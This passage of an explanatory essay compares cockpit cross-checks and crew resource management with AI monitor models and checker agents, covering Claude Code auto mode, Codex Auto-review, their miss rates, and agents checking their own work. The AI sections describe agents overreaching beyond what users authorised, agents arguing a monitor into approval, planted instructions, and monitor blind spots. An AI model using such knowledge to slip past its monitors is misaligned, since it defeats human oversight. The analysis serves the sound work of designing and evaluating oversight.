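All three takeoffs without flaps involved a failed warning, but this does not mean that takeoff warnings often fail. When the warning works, the crew stops the takeoff and there is no crash to investigate, so accident reports include nearly every case in which the warning failed and almost none in which it worked. Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, give an abandoned takeoff as an example of the feedback pilots get after a mistake such as setting the flaps wrongly.

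Somebody caught about half of the wrong settings that Berman saw, but none of those catches would appear in an accident report. Degani and Wiener searched the NTSB's records and an international database of 12,000 accident reports for their 1990 study. They decided against a statistical analysis, mainly because most of the reports gave the outcome but not the kind of checklist error that had contributed to it.

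The reports are also weak evidence about causes that are common on ordinary flights. The Spanair crew was late, and CIAIAC cites an NTSB study in which 55% of 31 accident flights had left late or were running behind schedule. If a smaller share of ordinary flights run late, this suggests that hurry is dangerous, but the figure doesn't include that comparison. In Berman's sample of 60 flights, the late ones had no more deviations than the others, though a sample that small could miss a modest effect.

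Known carelessness does not explain the accidents either. Colleagues of the Northwest captain said he always used the checklist, and one described him as strict and "by-the-book". Colleagues of the Spanair captain called him meticulous. Spanish inspectors had inspected Spanair flights 75 times in the year before the crash without noting any weakness in how crews worked together. CIAIAC doubted that such inspections show much, since crews take particular care over procedures when they know an inspector is watching.

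According to Dismukes and Berman's 2008 presentation, investigators attributed 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a task critical to the flight and the checklist did not catch it. These figures don't show how often checklists miss forgotten tasks, because they leave out the ones that checklists caught on flights that landed safely.

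## How rank and crew training affect whether errors are challenged

The crews at Detroit and Madrid apparently never noticed that their flaps were up. In two accidents in the late 1970s, junior crew members did notice a danger and mentioned it, but the captain carried on. To correct an error, a second person has to notice it, decide it is worth mentioning, say so clearly, and get the other pilot to act. If each step succeeds 80% of the time once the previous one has succeeded, the check corrects only 41% of errors (0.8⁴), so m is 59%.

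Rank can interfere with every step of noticing and challenging an error. A first officer may be less experienced than the captain, or may trust the captain and watch less closely. A first officer who sees something odd may assume that the captain has a reason for it, or worry that frequent corrections will make the cockpit tense. The first officer may then hint at the problem instead of naming it, and the captain has the authority to dismiss the concern. Captains also have to choose which errors to correct, because, as Dismukes and Berman point out, correcting every small one discourages the first officer from speaking openly.

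### Tenerife and Portland

On 27 March 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 began its takeoff in fog at Tenerife without clearance while a Pan American 747 was still taxiing on the same runway. The collision killed 583 people. The *Final Report Collision between B747 KLM and B747 PAN AM* (1978), from Spain's Ministerio de Fomento, attributes the accident mainly to the KLM captain, who was the airline's chief flying instructor.

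The first officer successfully challenged the captain once. According to the transcript in PBS NOVA's *The Final Eight Minutes*, when the captain began to advance the throttles, the first officer said they had no clearance from air traffic control, and the captain told him to ask for it. The controller replied with instructions for the route after takeoff. The captain started the takeoff while the first officer was still reading them back, and this time the first officer did not object.

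As the KLM aircraft gathered speed, the controller asked the Pan American crew to report when they were clear of the runway, and they agreed. Both messages were audible in the KLM cockpit, according to *B742 / B741, Tenerife Canary Islands Spain, 1977*. The flight engineer asked the captain whether the other aircraft was clear, and the captain answered emphatically that it was. *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (Secretary of Civil Aviation, Spain, 1978) lists this reply as part of the accident's fundamental cause. Nobody questioned the captain further. The engineer had noticed the right thing but raised it as a question, which the captain could settle with a "yes". A statement that Pan American had not yet reported clear would have been harder to dismiss.

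On 28 December 1978, United Airlines flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while the crew dealt with a landing gear fault and prepared the passengers for an emergency landing. When the captain proposed flying for another fifteen minutes, the flight engineer warned him that this would leave them very low on fuel. The captain still did not head for the runway in time, and the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed short of the airport, killing ten of the 189 people on board. The NTSB faulted him for not responding properly to the fuel state or to his crew's remarks about it. It also concluded that the other two flight crew members had either not fully grasped how serious the situation was or failed to convey their concern to him.

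These accidents were part of a wider pattern. *Effects of Flight Crew Role Assignment on Aviation Accidents and Incidents* (Becker and Ayton, 2024) describes how NASA researchers in the late 1970s found failures of leadership, communication and coordination in several US jet accidents. After the Portland accident, the NTSB recommended teaching captains to involve their crews in decisions and other crew members to be assertive. NASA and the airlines held a workshop on the subject in San Francisco in 1979, and airlines developed the training now called crew resource management (CRM) in the early 1980s. The first courses focused on authoritarian captains and unassertive juniors. CRM became mandatory for all pilots in 1995.

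### Who was flying in the accidents

The Portland accident is one of 37 in the NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), which covers major investigations from 1978 to 1990 in which the agency faulted the crew. The study identified 302 errors, 70 of which were failures to monitor or challenge another crew member's error. At least one such failure occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents (84%). In 53 of the 70 cases, the NTSB had named the unchallenged error as a cause of the accident.

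The study is more useful for comparing kinds of error, because accident records can't show how often crews fail to challenge errors. At least 28 of the 51 poor tactical decisions (55%) went unchallenged, compared with at least 11 of the 73 procedural errors (15%). Captains made 49 of the 51 poor tactical decisions. The most common was to continue an unstable approach, such as one flown too fast, when the crew should have abandoned the landing and climbed away (a go-around).

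If a captain forgets to switch on a piece of equipment, the first officer can point to the switch and nobody will argue. But to challenge a decision to continue an approach, the first officer has to conclude that the captain's judgment is wrong, and the captain may feel that their authority is being questioned. It is also hard to know when to speak, because the captain may be about to go around anyway and there is no clear point at which waiting becomes a mistake.

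The captain was flying in 30 of the 37 accidents. Pilots usually take turns, so about half would be expected. Captains may keep the controls in bad weather, and they normally steer on the ground, so the NTSB set aside 22 accidents in which such circumstances might explain who was flying. The captain was flying in 13 of the other 15. If captains fly exactly half the time, a count of 13 or more would occur by chance in about 1 in 270 samples of 15 accidents. But captains flew 37 of the 60 ordinary flights that Berman observed, and at that rate it would occur in about 1 in 28. The NTSB drew no conclusion from the imbalance.

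First officers' hesitation to challenge captains could explain this pattern, but captains may also be overworked when they are flying, because they have to control the aircraft and make the decisions at the same time. In a NASA simulator experiment that the NTSB cites, captains took longer to decide to shut down a failing engine when they were flying than when the first officer was.

Seven of the 16 accidents with data also happened on the pilots' first flight together. The NTSB estimated that such pairings made up only 3% to 11% of flights at four airlines. New partners may be slower to challenge each other, but they may also coordinate less well in other ways.

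### Captains and first officers as monitors

Berman also found that, on flights that landed safely, monitoring captains trapped 27.9% of the flying first officer's deviations, while monitoring first officers trapped 12.1% of the flying captain's. Dismukes and Berman emphasise that these data cannot show whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or spoke up less often.

Flying captains and flying first officers each corrected fewer than one in ten of the monitoring pilot's deviations, with no clear difference by rank. If first officers were reluctant to correct captains in every situation, there would probably be a gap here too. But flying pilots are busy and catch so few deviations that a gap could be hard to detect.

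Even if first officers caught as many deviations as captains, 72% would still be missed, so rank can explain only part of why so few are caught.

A simulator experiment by Behrend and Dehais (2020), which Becker and Ayton summarise, helps separate noticing an error from acting on it. In the experiment, 62 airline pilots faced a landing with a tailwind that required them to go around under company procedures. Only about half did. Captains and first officers who were flying did not differ significantly, but among pilots who were monitoring, significantly more captains than first officers started a go-around. If first officers were worse at spotting the tailwind or remembering the rule, they should have done worse when flying as well. The result suggests that rank matters mostly after the error has been noticed, though pilots may also watch the wind less closely when someone else is flying.

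A study of 200 voluntary incident reports is consistent with this. In *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues looked at who eventually detected each monitoring error. Captains did so slightly more often than first officers, but neither rank nor task seemed important. The reports cover only errors that somebody noticed and chose to report, so they may not represent errors that both pilots missed.

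### How pilots phrase a correction

To study wording separately, researchers must ensure every pilot knows about the error. Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, gave 157 male pilots from three US airlines eight written incidents and asked them to write exactly what they would say. In one incident, the other pilot was flying towards an area of heavy rain 25 miles ahead, with thunderstorms reported nearby. Captains read that a first officer was flying, and first officers read that a captain was. The instructions also stated the goal of keeping the aircraft out of the storm, so the pilots didn't have to notice the problem or decide whether to mention it.

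The researchers sorted requests to the other pilot into six kinds, from most to least direct.

| Kind of request | Example | What the listener still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." | Nothing |
| Statement of what the crew must do | "I think we need to deviate right about now." | Who should act |
| Suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." | How urgent it is |
| Question | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" | Which way to turn |
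| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." | Whether it is a request |
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." | What to do about it |

Captains mostly used commands and first officers mostly used hints, each three times as often as the other did. The same difference appeared in a smaller group of female pilots.

Captains and first officers both became more direct when the situation was more dangerous. Fischer reports in *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse* that the three most direct kinds of request rose from 24% to 47% of first officers' requests, though hints were still their most common single choice. In high-risk situations, first officers used hints, the least direct kind of correction, more often if the captain's mistake was embarrassing.

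The gap between captains and first officers was smaller among 376 pilots from three European countries, and first officers in one of those countries switched mainly to commands when the risk was high. Surveys of attitudes had led the researchers to expect a larger gap in Europe. A pilot's general opinion about questioning captains may not reliably predict what that pilot would say about a particular storm.

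The written answers also cover only what a pilot would say first. Fischer and Orasanu did not test what a first officer would say if the captain ignored a hint.

The crash of an Air Florida Boeing 737 in Washington in 1982 shows how indirect remarks can fail. Before takeoff, the first officer repeatedly mentioned the ice on the aircraft. He suggested checking the wings again, and the captain replied that they would be leaving soon. During the takeoff run, ice made an engine reading falsely high, and the first officer said it was not right. The captain said that it was. The first officer disagreed, then added, "Ah, maybe it is." He had mentioned both problems but never told the captain to stop. The captain's confidence also seems to have made him doubt what he had seen.

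Pilots rate some other ways of correcting a colleague as more effective than commands. Fischer and Orasanu asked 63 pilots to imagine that they had made an error and to rate each way a colleague might correct it. Captains rated a first officer's hints, preferences and statements of what the crew must do above commands. Both ranks gave higher ratings to requests that came with a reason. Even in dangerous situations, they preferred "we need to" to a command.

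The ratings don't show which words would make a captain act. The researchers defined an effective correction partly as one that maintained good relations in the crew, which favours politeness. Fischer also cites Linde's (1988) analysis of real crew conversations, which found that captains were less likely to act on a first officer's suggestion if it was indirect. "We need to turn right to avoid that storm" may be a good compromise, since it states the action and the reason without sounding like an order from a junior.

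A first officer may obey a captain's order without checking it. A 1997 review by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, includes a 1994 crash at Charlotte, North Carolina, that killed 37 people. Just before the crash, the captain gave the first officer an incorrect order, and the first officer did not question it. The first officer could have stopped the error from spreading, but the order came from the person with final authority.

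### What crew training teaches

CRM courses cover decision-making and workload, and teach pilots to ask questions, to state the course of action they think best, and to keep pressing a concern when others disagree. The FAA guidance that the NTSB endorsed in 1994 has three parts. Pilots first learn the ideas through lectures, group exercises and videos. They then practise as a full crew in a simulator and watch recordings of themselves. Finally, instructors and managers reinforce the same behaviour in everyday flying.

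Besco (1995), whom Dismukes and Berman cite, proposed raising a concern in four steps: probe, alert, challenge and, as a last resort, give an emergency warning. If a captain is approaching the runway 20 knots too fast, the first officer might first ask, "Are you planning to slow down soon?" and then say, "We're 20 knots fast." If the captain still does nothing, the first officer could say, "We're not stable, so we need to go around," and finally, "Go around now!"

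A set sequence of challenges lets a first officer begin politely without having to improvise if the captain ignores the first remark. If both pilots have learned the sequence, the captain should also recognise that the second call is more serious than the first. But the steps take time. An aircraft descending at 700 feet a minute covers its last 500 feet in about 43 seconds, so a first officer who first speaks at that height may need to skip some of them.

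Airlines can also decide in advance what one pilot must say and how the other must respond. At the airlines Berman observed, if an approach was still unstable at a certain height, the monitoring pilot had to say so and the crew had to go around. The first officer then only has to compare the speed with a limit. The captain can't reasonably take the call as personal criticism, because the airline requires it whoever is flying. Some airlines also instruct the monitoring pilot to take control if the pilot flying doesn't respond to two challenges.

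These rules work only if crews follow them. In eight of the 11 unstable approaches Berman saw, the crew continued past the height at which they should have gone around, and landed. All eight aircraft became stable before touchdown, but one did so only at 200 feet and landed long. Dismukes and Berman think some pilots may have seen that the aircraft was nearly stable and considered a go-around unnecessary. If airlines tolerate such exceptions, first officers again have to judge whether to speak up.

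Captains can make challenges easier by asking for them. One captain on Berman's flights asked the first officer, "Are you watching me?" before setting the switches. First officers can also use the checklist to raise an awkward matter. On another flight, the captain had skipped the departure briefing, and when the checklist reached that item he only asked whether there were any questions. The first officer said he would like a briefing and gave one himself, and the captain joined in.

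Practice in challenging errors is harder to arrange than classroom teaching. In a realistic simulator flight, the pilot flying may make no mistakes, leaving the other pilot nothing to challenge. The NTSB therefore suggested that the pilot flying sometimes make a mistake deliberately. At the time, three of the eight large US airlines in a pilots' union survey did not provide realistic simulator flights for pilots moving up to first officer.

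The NTSB was still asking for assertiveness training thirty years after Portland, following a 2009 crash in which the first officer did not press the captain about continuing an approach with a flap fault. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the agency wanted role-play or simulator exercises in which first officers practise voicing concerns and captains learn to support them.

### Whether the training works

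Most evaluations of CRM measure what pilots think, know and do after the course. Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies in 2001 and found that pilots generally liked the training, learned from it and changed their behaviour as intended. They could not establish whether the training made flying safer. A 2008 meta-analysis of 16 studies by O'Connor and colleagues found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. But attitudes tend to return to their earlier levels without recurrent training, according to FAA guidance that the NTSB quotes.

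An effect on accidents is much harder to detect because accidents are so rare. The 37 accidents in the NTSB's study amount to fewer than three a year. Suppose new training prevented a quarter of them. If accidents occur independently at a steady rate, researchers would need almost 40 years of data from before the training and 40 from after it to have an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Aircraft, warning systems and air traffic control would all have changed during that time.

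The decline in passenger deaths around the time CRM began is weak evidence that CRM reduced them. The NTSB gives a rate of 0.42 passenger deaths per million boardings for 1970–78, 0.30 for 1979–85 and 0.18 for 1986–88. These figures are compatible with a benefit from CRM, but the first drop came when the training was just beginning.

Accident investigations also can't show how many accidents CRM courses prevented. The GAO examined 169 accidents involving major US airlines between 1983 and 1995 and attributed about 30% of them partly to the pilots. In at least a third of those, it judged that the crew had not used CRM principles correctly, but this shows only that some crews did not do what the courses taught.

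Becker and Ayton make the strongest recent case that CRM has fallen short. They analysed 841 accidents and serious incidents worldwide from 2000 to 2020, after CRM training had become mandatory. Significantly more happened when the captain was flying than when the first officer was, and the captains' share grew over the period. Most of the aircraft had no technical fault or emergency, and the researchers judged that the crew could have prevented 88% of the events. They conclude that CRM fails to prevent ineffective teamwork.

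Becker and Ayton's data support only the narrower conclusion that CRM training hasn't removed whatever makes flights riskier with the captain at the controls. The training could still have prevented accidents. If there were 80 accidents with the captain flying and 40 with the first officer flying, and CRM halved both numbers, the captain would still be flying in two-thirds of the accidents. The captain's workload could also explain the imbalance, as Becker and Ayton acknowledge. An earlier study by Boss (2012) found no association between who was flying and the number of accidents, but it covered only 50 US accidents.

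*The evolution of Crew Resource Management training in commercial aviation* (1999) presents CRM techniques as ways to avoid errors, trap those that occur and limit the consequences of the rest. By that standard, the share of errors that crews trap is a better test of the training than whether they still make errors. The first officers Berman observed trapped few of their captains' deviations, about two decades after airlines began teaching CRM. But nobody made comparable observations before the training, so the rate may have been even lower then. Dismukes and Berman also feared that some CRM training had become a formality as airlines cut costs.

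The courses may also have concentrated on the wrong step. *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety* (Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes, 2002) reports that CRM made pilots better at challenging others, but that many courses taught little about how to monitor. It cites an archive of more than 2,000 observed flights in which crews failed to detect 64% of their unintentional errors. Observers may have counted some errors as undetected when a pilot noticed them but kept quiet. But if the figure is even roughly right, assertiveness training alone can't help with most errors, because crews don't notice them.

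US Airways, where two of the paper's authors flew, responded by training pilots to monitor. Instructors introduced small faults in the simulator, such as an autopilot that failed to level off at the right altitude. Pilots usually missed the faults at first but learned to look for them by about the third session. The airline had not yet measured whether this carried over to ordinary flights.

Airlines can also change who checks whom. Becker and Ayton describe a European airline that had the first officer fly from the start of the descent until the crew decided whether to land, leaving the captain free to monitor. The captain then has less to do at once, and corrections come from the captain, who finds it easier to give them than the first officer does. But first officers would still have to challenge a captain's bad decision, and a captain who never flew approaches would lose practice at them.

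## How AI checker agents and monitor models are set up

Developers decide what information an AI checker receives, which model it runs on, and whether its objection stops the work. They can withhold the history of the task and the other agent's opinion from it. An airline can choose which pilot reads the checklist, but it can't control what that pilot remembers from the last half hour or hears from the captain.

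### The cockpit roles among agents

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a date function and install the new version. A monitor model could review each command before it runs, and a checker agent could review the finished code.

| Part of the check | Cockpit | Monitor model | Checker agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the list | The pilot reading the card | The monitor, which has rules about dangerous actions | The checker, which has the user's request and perhaps some tests |
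| Who acts | The pilot who sets the flaps | The coding agent | The coding agent |
| Who verifies | The answering pilot, and ideally the reader too | The monitor | The checker |
| What counts as a response | The actual setting, spoken aloud | "Allow" or "block" | A pass, or a list of faults |
| Who can stop the action | Either pilot can object, and the captain decides | The software, which holds the command until the monitor allows it | Whoever accepts or rejects the code |

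A monitor reviews the actions an agent takes, so it is better suited to catching harmful actions than missing ones. If a coding agent forgets to make a backup, the monitor has no backup command to review, though it may still flag a later command that would overwrite the data. A pilots' checklist can catch an omission because it lists the flaps even if both pilots have forgotten them. A checker agent that compares the finished work with the request also has a better chance than a monitor of noticing an omission.

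Pilots also watch each other, whereas the coding agent doesn't check the monitor and so can't catch its mistakes. But a monitor with the power to block can stop a command without persuading anyone, while a first officer has to persuade the captain.

The comparison with pilots is weakest when the two agents are copies of one model. Pilots from the same course have still flown different flights and made different mistakes, whereas the copies share all their training and differ only in their input and the randomness in how they choose words. If both did the same task from the same input, they would have the same chance of failing on each item, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. A copy can still catch some of the doer's errors because judging a command is a different task from writing one, though it may also be biased towards output from its own model.

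### What developers can choose

A checker can continue in the doer's session or start in a fresh context. In the same session, it has everything the doer found out, but also any errors in the session, such as a mistaken remark about time zones. A fresh context leaves out the remark, but it may also leave out useful information, such as the user's explanation of a date format.

Developers can also use the same model for both jobs or a different one for each. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The reviewer and the code writer are the same underlying model with different tasks. The team expects both to improve together, so the writer should not become more capable than its reviewer. A different model would have had different training, but developers can only find out how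 much its errors overlap with the doer's by measuring them.

A checker that sees the doer's explanation may find evidence faster, or it may accept a bad argument. The nurse who asked a colleague to confirm 5 millilitres created the same problem by giving the colleague the answer along with the syringe.

Tools let a checker gather its own evidence. The OpenAI team compared a reviewer that received only the changed lines of code with one that could open the whole project and run the program. The reviewer with more access caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms. Making the reviewer stricter would not have achieved both.

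Checking an action before it runs can prevent harm but delays the work. Checking it afterwards can take the results into account, but is too late to stop, for example, an agent from sending out a password. OpenAI uses both kinds of check for its staff's coding agents (OpenAI, 2026). One agent reviews risky actions in advance, and if security software later raises an alert, another examines the logs and passes its analysis to the security team.

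Finally, a checker can block the work or only comment on it. OpenAI's code reviewer only comments, and the programmer decides what to do. The team accepted somewhat more missed problems in return for fewer false alarms, because it expected programmers to stop using a reviewer that raised too many. Programmers changed their code after about 53% of the reviewer's comments.

### When a person approves every command

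Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user for permission before running most commands or changing files. After many requests, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls approval fatigue.

Users approved 93% of the requests, according to that post from March. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports 97%. An attentive person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests they look harder at plans, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

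For the August article, Anthropic tested people's attention directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

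The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue therefore explains only part of the result, because they missed most of the commands even near the start. They may also have been less careful than they would be with their own files, so the experiment is probably better evidence of the decline during a session than of how often people miss dangerous commands at work.

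A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that turns permission requests off. Nobody reviews the commands in those sessions before they run, so m is 1 for this check.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a monitor model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026 and has since become the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

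Claude Code first sorts each action by fixed rules. The agent can usually read files and edit those inside the project folder without review, because the user can later check the edits against a record of earlier versions. Users can also set narrow rules that allow or forbid particular commands. Most other actions go to the monitor, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

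The monitor receives the user's messages, the agent's earlier commands and the command it is about to run. It compares that command with a list of dangerous actions, such as deleting shared data or sending secrets elsewhere, then with a list of exceptions. It also checks whether the user authorised this particular action. A request to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code) would not authorise the agent to delete branches on a shared server, because the user might have meant only the copies on their own computer.

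The review has up to two stages. In the first, the monitor gives a one-word verdict, with a bias towards blocking. If the verdict is to allow the command, it runs. Otherwise, the same monitor reviews the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and either allows or blocks the command.

When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user normally has to approve actions again. If the monitor returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action, according to Anthropic's current documentation. By contrast, the takeoff warning at Detroit gave no alarm when it failed, so its failure did not stop the takeoff.

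Anthropic removes the agent's own messages so that the agent can't talk the monitor into a bad decision. An agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, and a monitor that read this could accept it without looking for the approval. At Tenerife, the KLM captain's emphatic answer ended the flight engineer's challenge in much the same way.

The monitor doesn't receive the contents of files and web pages that the agent has read, because these can contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate program scans that material and warns the agent if it looks suspicious. Withholding the material also deprives the monitor of some useful information. For example, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

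Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs to the monitor on real cases of an agent overreaching. The monitor did worse when it also received the agent's messages and the material the agent had read. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it received only the commands, but it also blocked actions the user had clearly asked for. The chosen design resembles an independent medicine check between two nurses.

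The monitor now receives some facts that don't depend on the agent's account. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks for such work and sends the result to the monitor. Anthropic added this kind of context after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Agents can also delegate work to other agents, which makes it harder to trace who authorized an action. An instruction from the first agent looks to the second like a request from the user. The monitor therefore reviews the task when the first agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with what the user wrote. It then reviews the second agent's actions and final report.

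The monitor is usually another Claude model. With some exceptions, it is Claude Sonnet 5 by default, regardless of which Claude model the user has chosen as the agent. If Sonnet 5 is unavailable, the monitor usually runs on the session's own model, so the agent and monitor are copies of the same model.

### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic's March figures show what each stage contributes.

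| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 actions from employees' sessions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Auto mode's second stage can only clear actions that the first stage has flagged, so it can't catch anything the first stage missed. An extra checker who can stop the work could. The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also clears about one in nine of the real overreaching actions that the first stage caught.

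At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, auto mode wrongly blocks about 40 in every 10,000 actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, it would also stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones, which makes about five false alarms for each dangerous action stopped. That many false alarms would wear out a person, but here the agent usually just has to try again.

The miss rate is much less certain. The monitor missed about nine of the 52 actions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or that were flagged afterwards, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If the monitor overlooks the same things as people do, its true miss rate is higher.

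In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the monitor treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. The agent may have made the same mistake. If so, withholding the agent's explanation from the monitor wouldn't help, because both models misread the user's own words.

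In August, Anthropic gave auto mode the same 1,053 dangerous commands as the human testers. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so both missed 110, compared with about 100 if their misses had been independent. Auto mode missed 12% of the commands that testers missed and 4% of those they stopped. This suggests that some commands were harder for both to catch, though the 4% is based on only six commands. Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have reduced the number of missed commands only from 116 to 110.

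However, this experiment doesn't test whether the monitor shares the coding agent's blind spots, because the dangerous commands were planted and didn't come from the agent's own mistakes. They were also clearly dangerous, whereas an agent that overreaches usually takes what looks like a reasonable next step.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and may have chosen differently for risky work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode, so they don't measure the rate of harm across all sessions.

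### Auto-review in Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. In the default setup it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it can't use the network. To do anything else, it has to ask permission. With Auto-review, the request goes to a second Codex agent instead of the user.

This reviewer receives more than Anthropic's monitor. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the reviewer's inputs as the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant commands and their results, and the exact action that needs approval. The reviewer does not see the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up more information without changing anything, although it rarely does.

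The reviewer then approves or denies the request and gives a reason. After a denial, the agent has to find a genuinely safer approach or stop and ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer considers it again and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let the user override that kind of denial.

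Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, separated the reviewer from the main agent because the main agent's training rewards finishing the task, which creates pressure to treat a permission request as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. Separating the roles gives the two agents different tasks but doesn't by itself give them different knowledge.

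The team reports that Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. Its illustrative snapshot covers 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Interruptions therefore fell from 720 to three, a 240-fold reduction, which is consistent with the reported figure.

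This measures convenience. A reviewer that approved everything would never interrupt the user at all.

The approval rate of about 99% has a similar limitation. Trębacz and colleagues measured it on requests from March 2026 that users had already approved, so it shows how often the reviewer agreed with those users. If some of them approved requests without reading them, the reviewer may sometimes have been wrong to agree, and a few of its denials may have been correct.

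The team estimated misses using mostly artificial cases. The reviewer, which ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, caught 90.3% of overreaching actions. It also caught 99.3% of attacks that used planted instructions, across the three kinds tested. These results can't be compared directly with the 17% miss rate of Anthropic's auto mode on real actions, because the kind of test can make a large difference. Auto mode missed only 5.7% of artificial attempts to send data out.

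The reviewer also judges only requests to leave the sandbox, which made up about 7% of all actions in the snapshot. The team warns that Auto-review does not protect against a model deliberately hiding its intentions, and recommends other kinds of monitoring for that.

### Whether doer and monitor fail together

Neither company's approval or miss rates show whether the monitor is worse at catching its own doer's errors than other doers' errors. To find out, researchers would need to give one monitor real mistakes by several doers, matched for difficulty, and compare its miss rates across doers.

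OpenAI's work on code review comes closest to testing whether a reviewer shares blind spots with the model it checks. The reviewer found a larger share of the known faults in human-written code than in code written by Codex, which has the same underlying model as the reviewer. As the researchers reduced the reviewer's computing time, its performance also fell faster on Codex's code. Shared blind spots could explain both results, but so could faults that are harder to find in Codex's code. The test also used only faults that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it left out any that every version of the model misses.

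In everyday use the difference was small. Programmers changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on work done entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for human work. Trębacz and colleagues took this as a sign that using the same model had not meaningfully weakened the check. But these percentages cover only what the reviewer commented on, so they don't reflect faults that both the writer and the reviewer missed.

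## When a model checks its own work

Many agents have no separate reviewer and check their own work, like a pilot who both reads the checklist and answers it. Some configuration redundancy remains, because the agent does the work first and then checks it.

Early tests of self-checking were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked language models to review their own answers to school maths problems and answer again without outside feedback. GPT-4 got 9 of 200 problems wrong at first and 22 wrong after two reviews. Since 191 of its first answers were already correct, it had far more chances to introduce an error than to fix one, and it introduced more than it fixed. Some earlier studies had found that self-correction helped, but the researchers had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

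GPT-4 could only reread its answers in that experiment. Current agents can run programs and inspect the results, which gives them more evidence for checking their work.

### What ten agents caught

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on TerminalBench2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. One task is to complete an unfinished mathematical proof and run a program that checks it. Each agent attempted every task three times.

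You can't tell from an agent's final result how good its checks were, because the agent may have fixed some errors along the way. So the researchers looked at the point when the agent first had a complete solution. Three language models read the record of each attempt to find that point and to classify the result of the agent's next checks. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and ran the official grader. They compared the agent's own check with the grader's verdict for about 2,500 solutions.

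Agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases, although their basic instructions didn't tell them to. They detected 61% of their wrong solutions and repaired 49% of those, or about 30% of all their wrong solutions. In a cockpit, the repair is usually the easy part, because a pilot who notices that the flaps are up can move the lever, but an agent may see that a program gives the wrong answer and still not find out why.

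The 61% depends on how the three models classified the checks. They counted even a narrow check as a pass. If an agent confirmed that a file existed but never opened it, and the contents were wrong, they counted a missed error. They also counted an error as detected if the evidence appeared in the output, even if the agent initially overlooked it, so the agents may have noticed fewer than 61%. On 20 attempts that people also labelled, the models agreed with them 77% to 87% of the time.

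The figure also covers only the first round of checks. Agents could find and fix more errors later, and the share of correct solutions rose from 32% at the first complete attempt to 57% at the end.

### What a pass is worth

When an agent's first checks found no error, the solution was correct only 52% of the time. Yet 90% of correct solutions passed. Both figures can be true because most of the first solutions were wrong. With the earlier formula for the value of a pass, an error rate p of 68.1%, a miss rate m of 38.6% and a false-alarm rate f of 9.75% give

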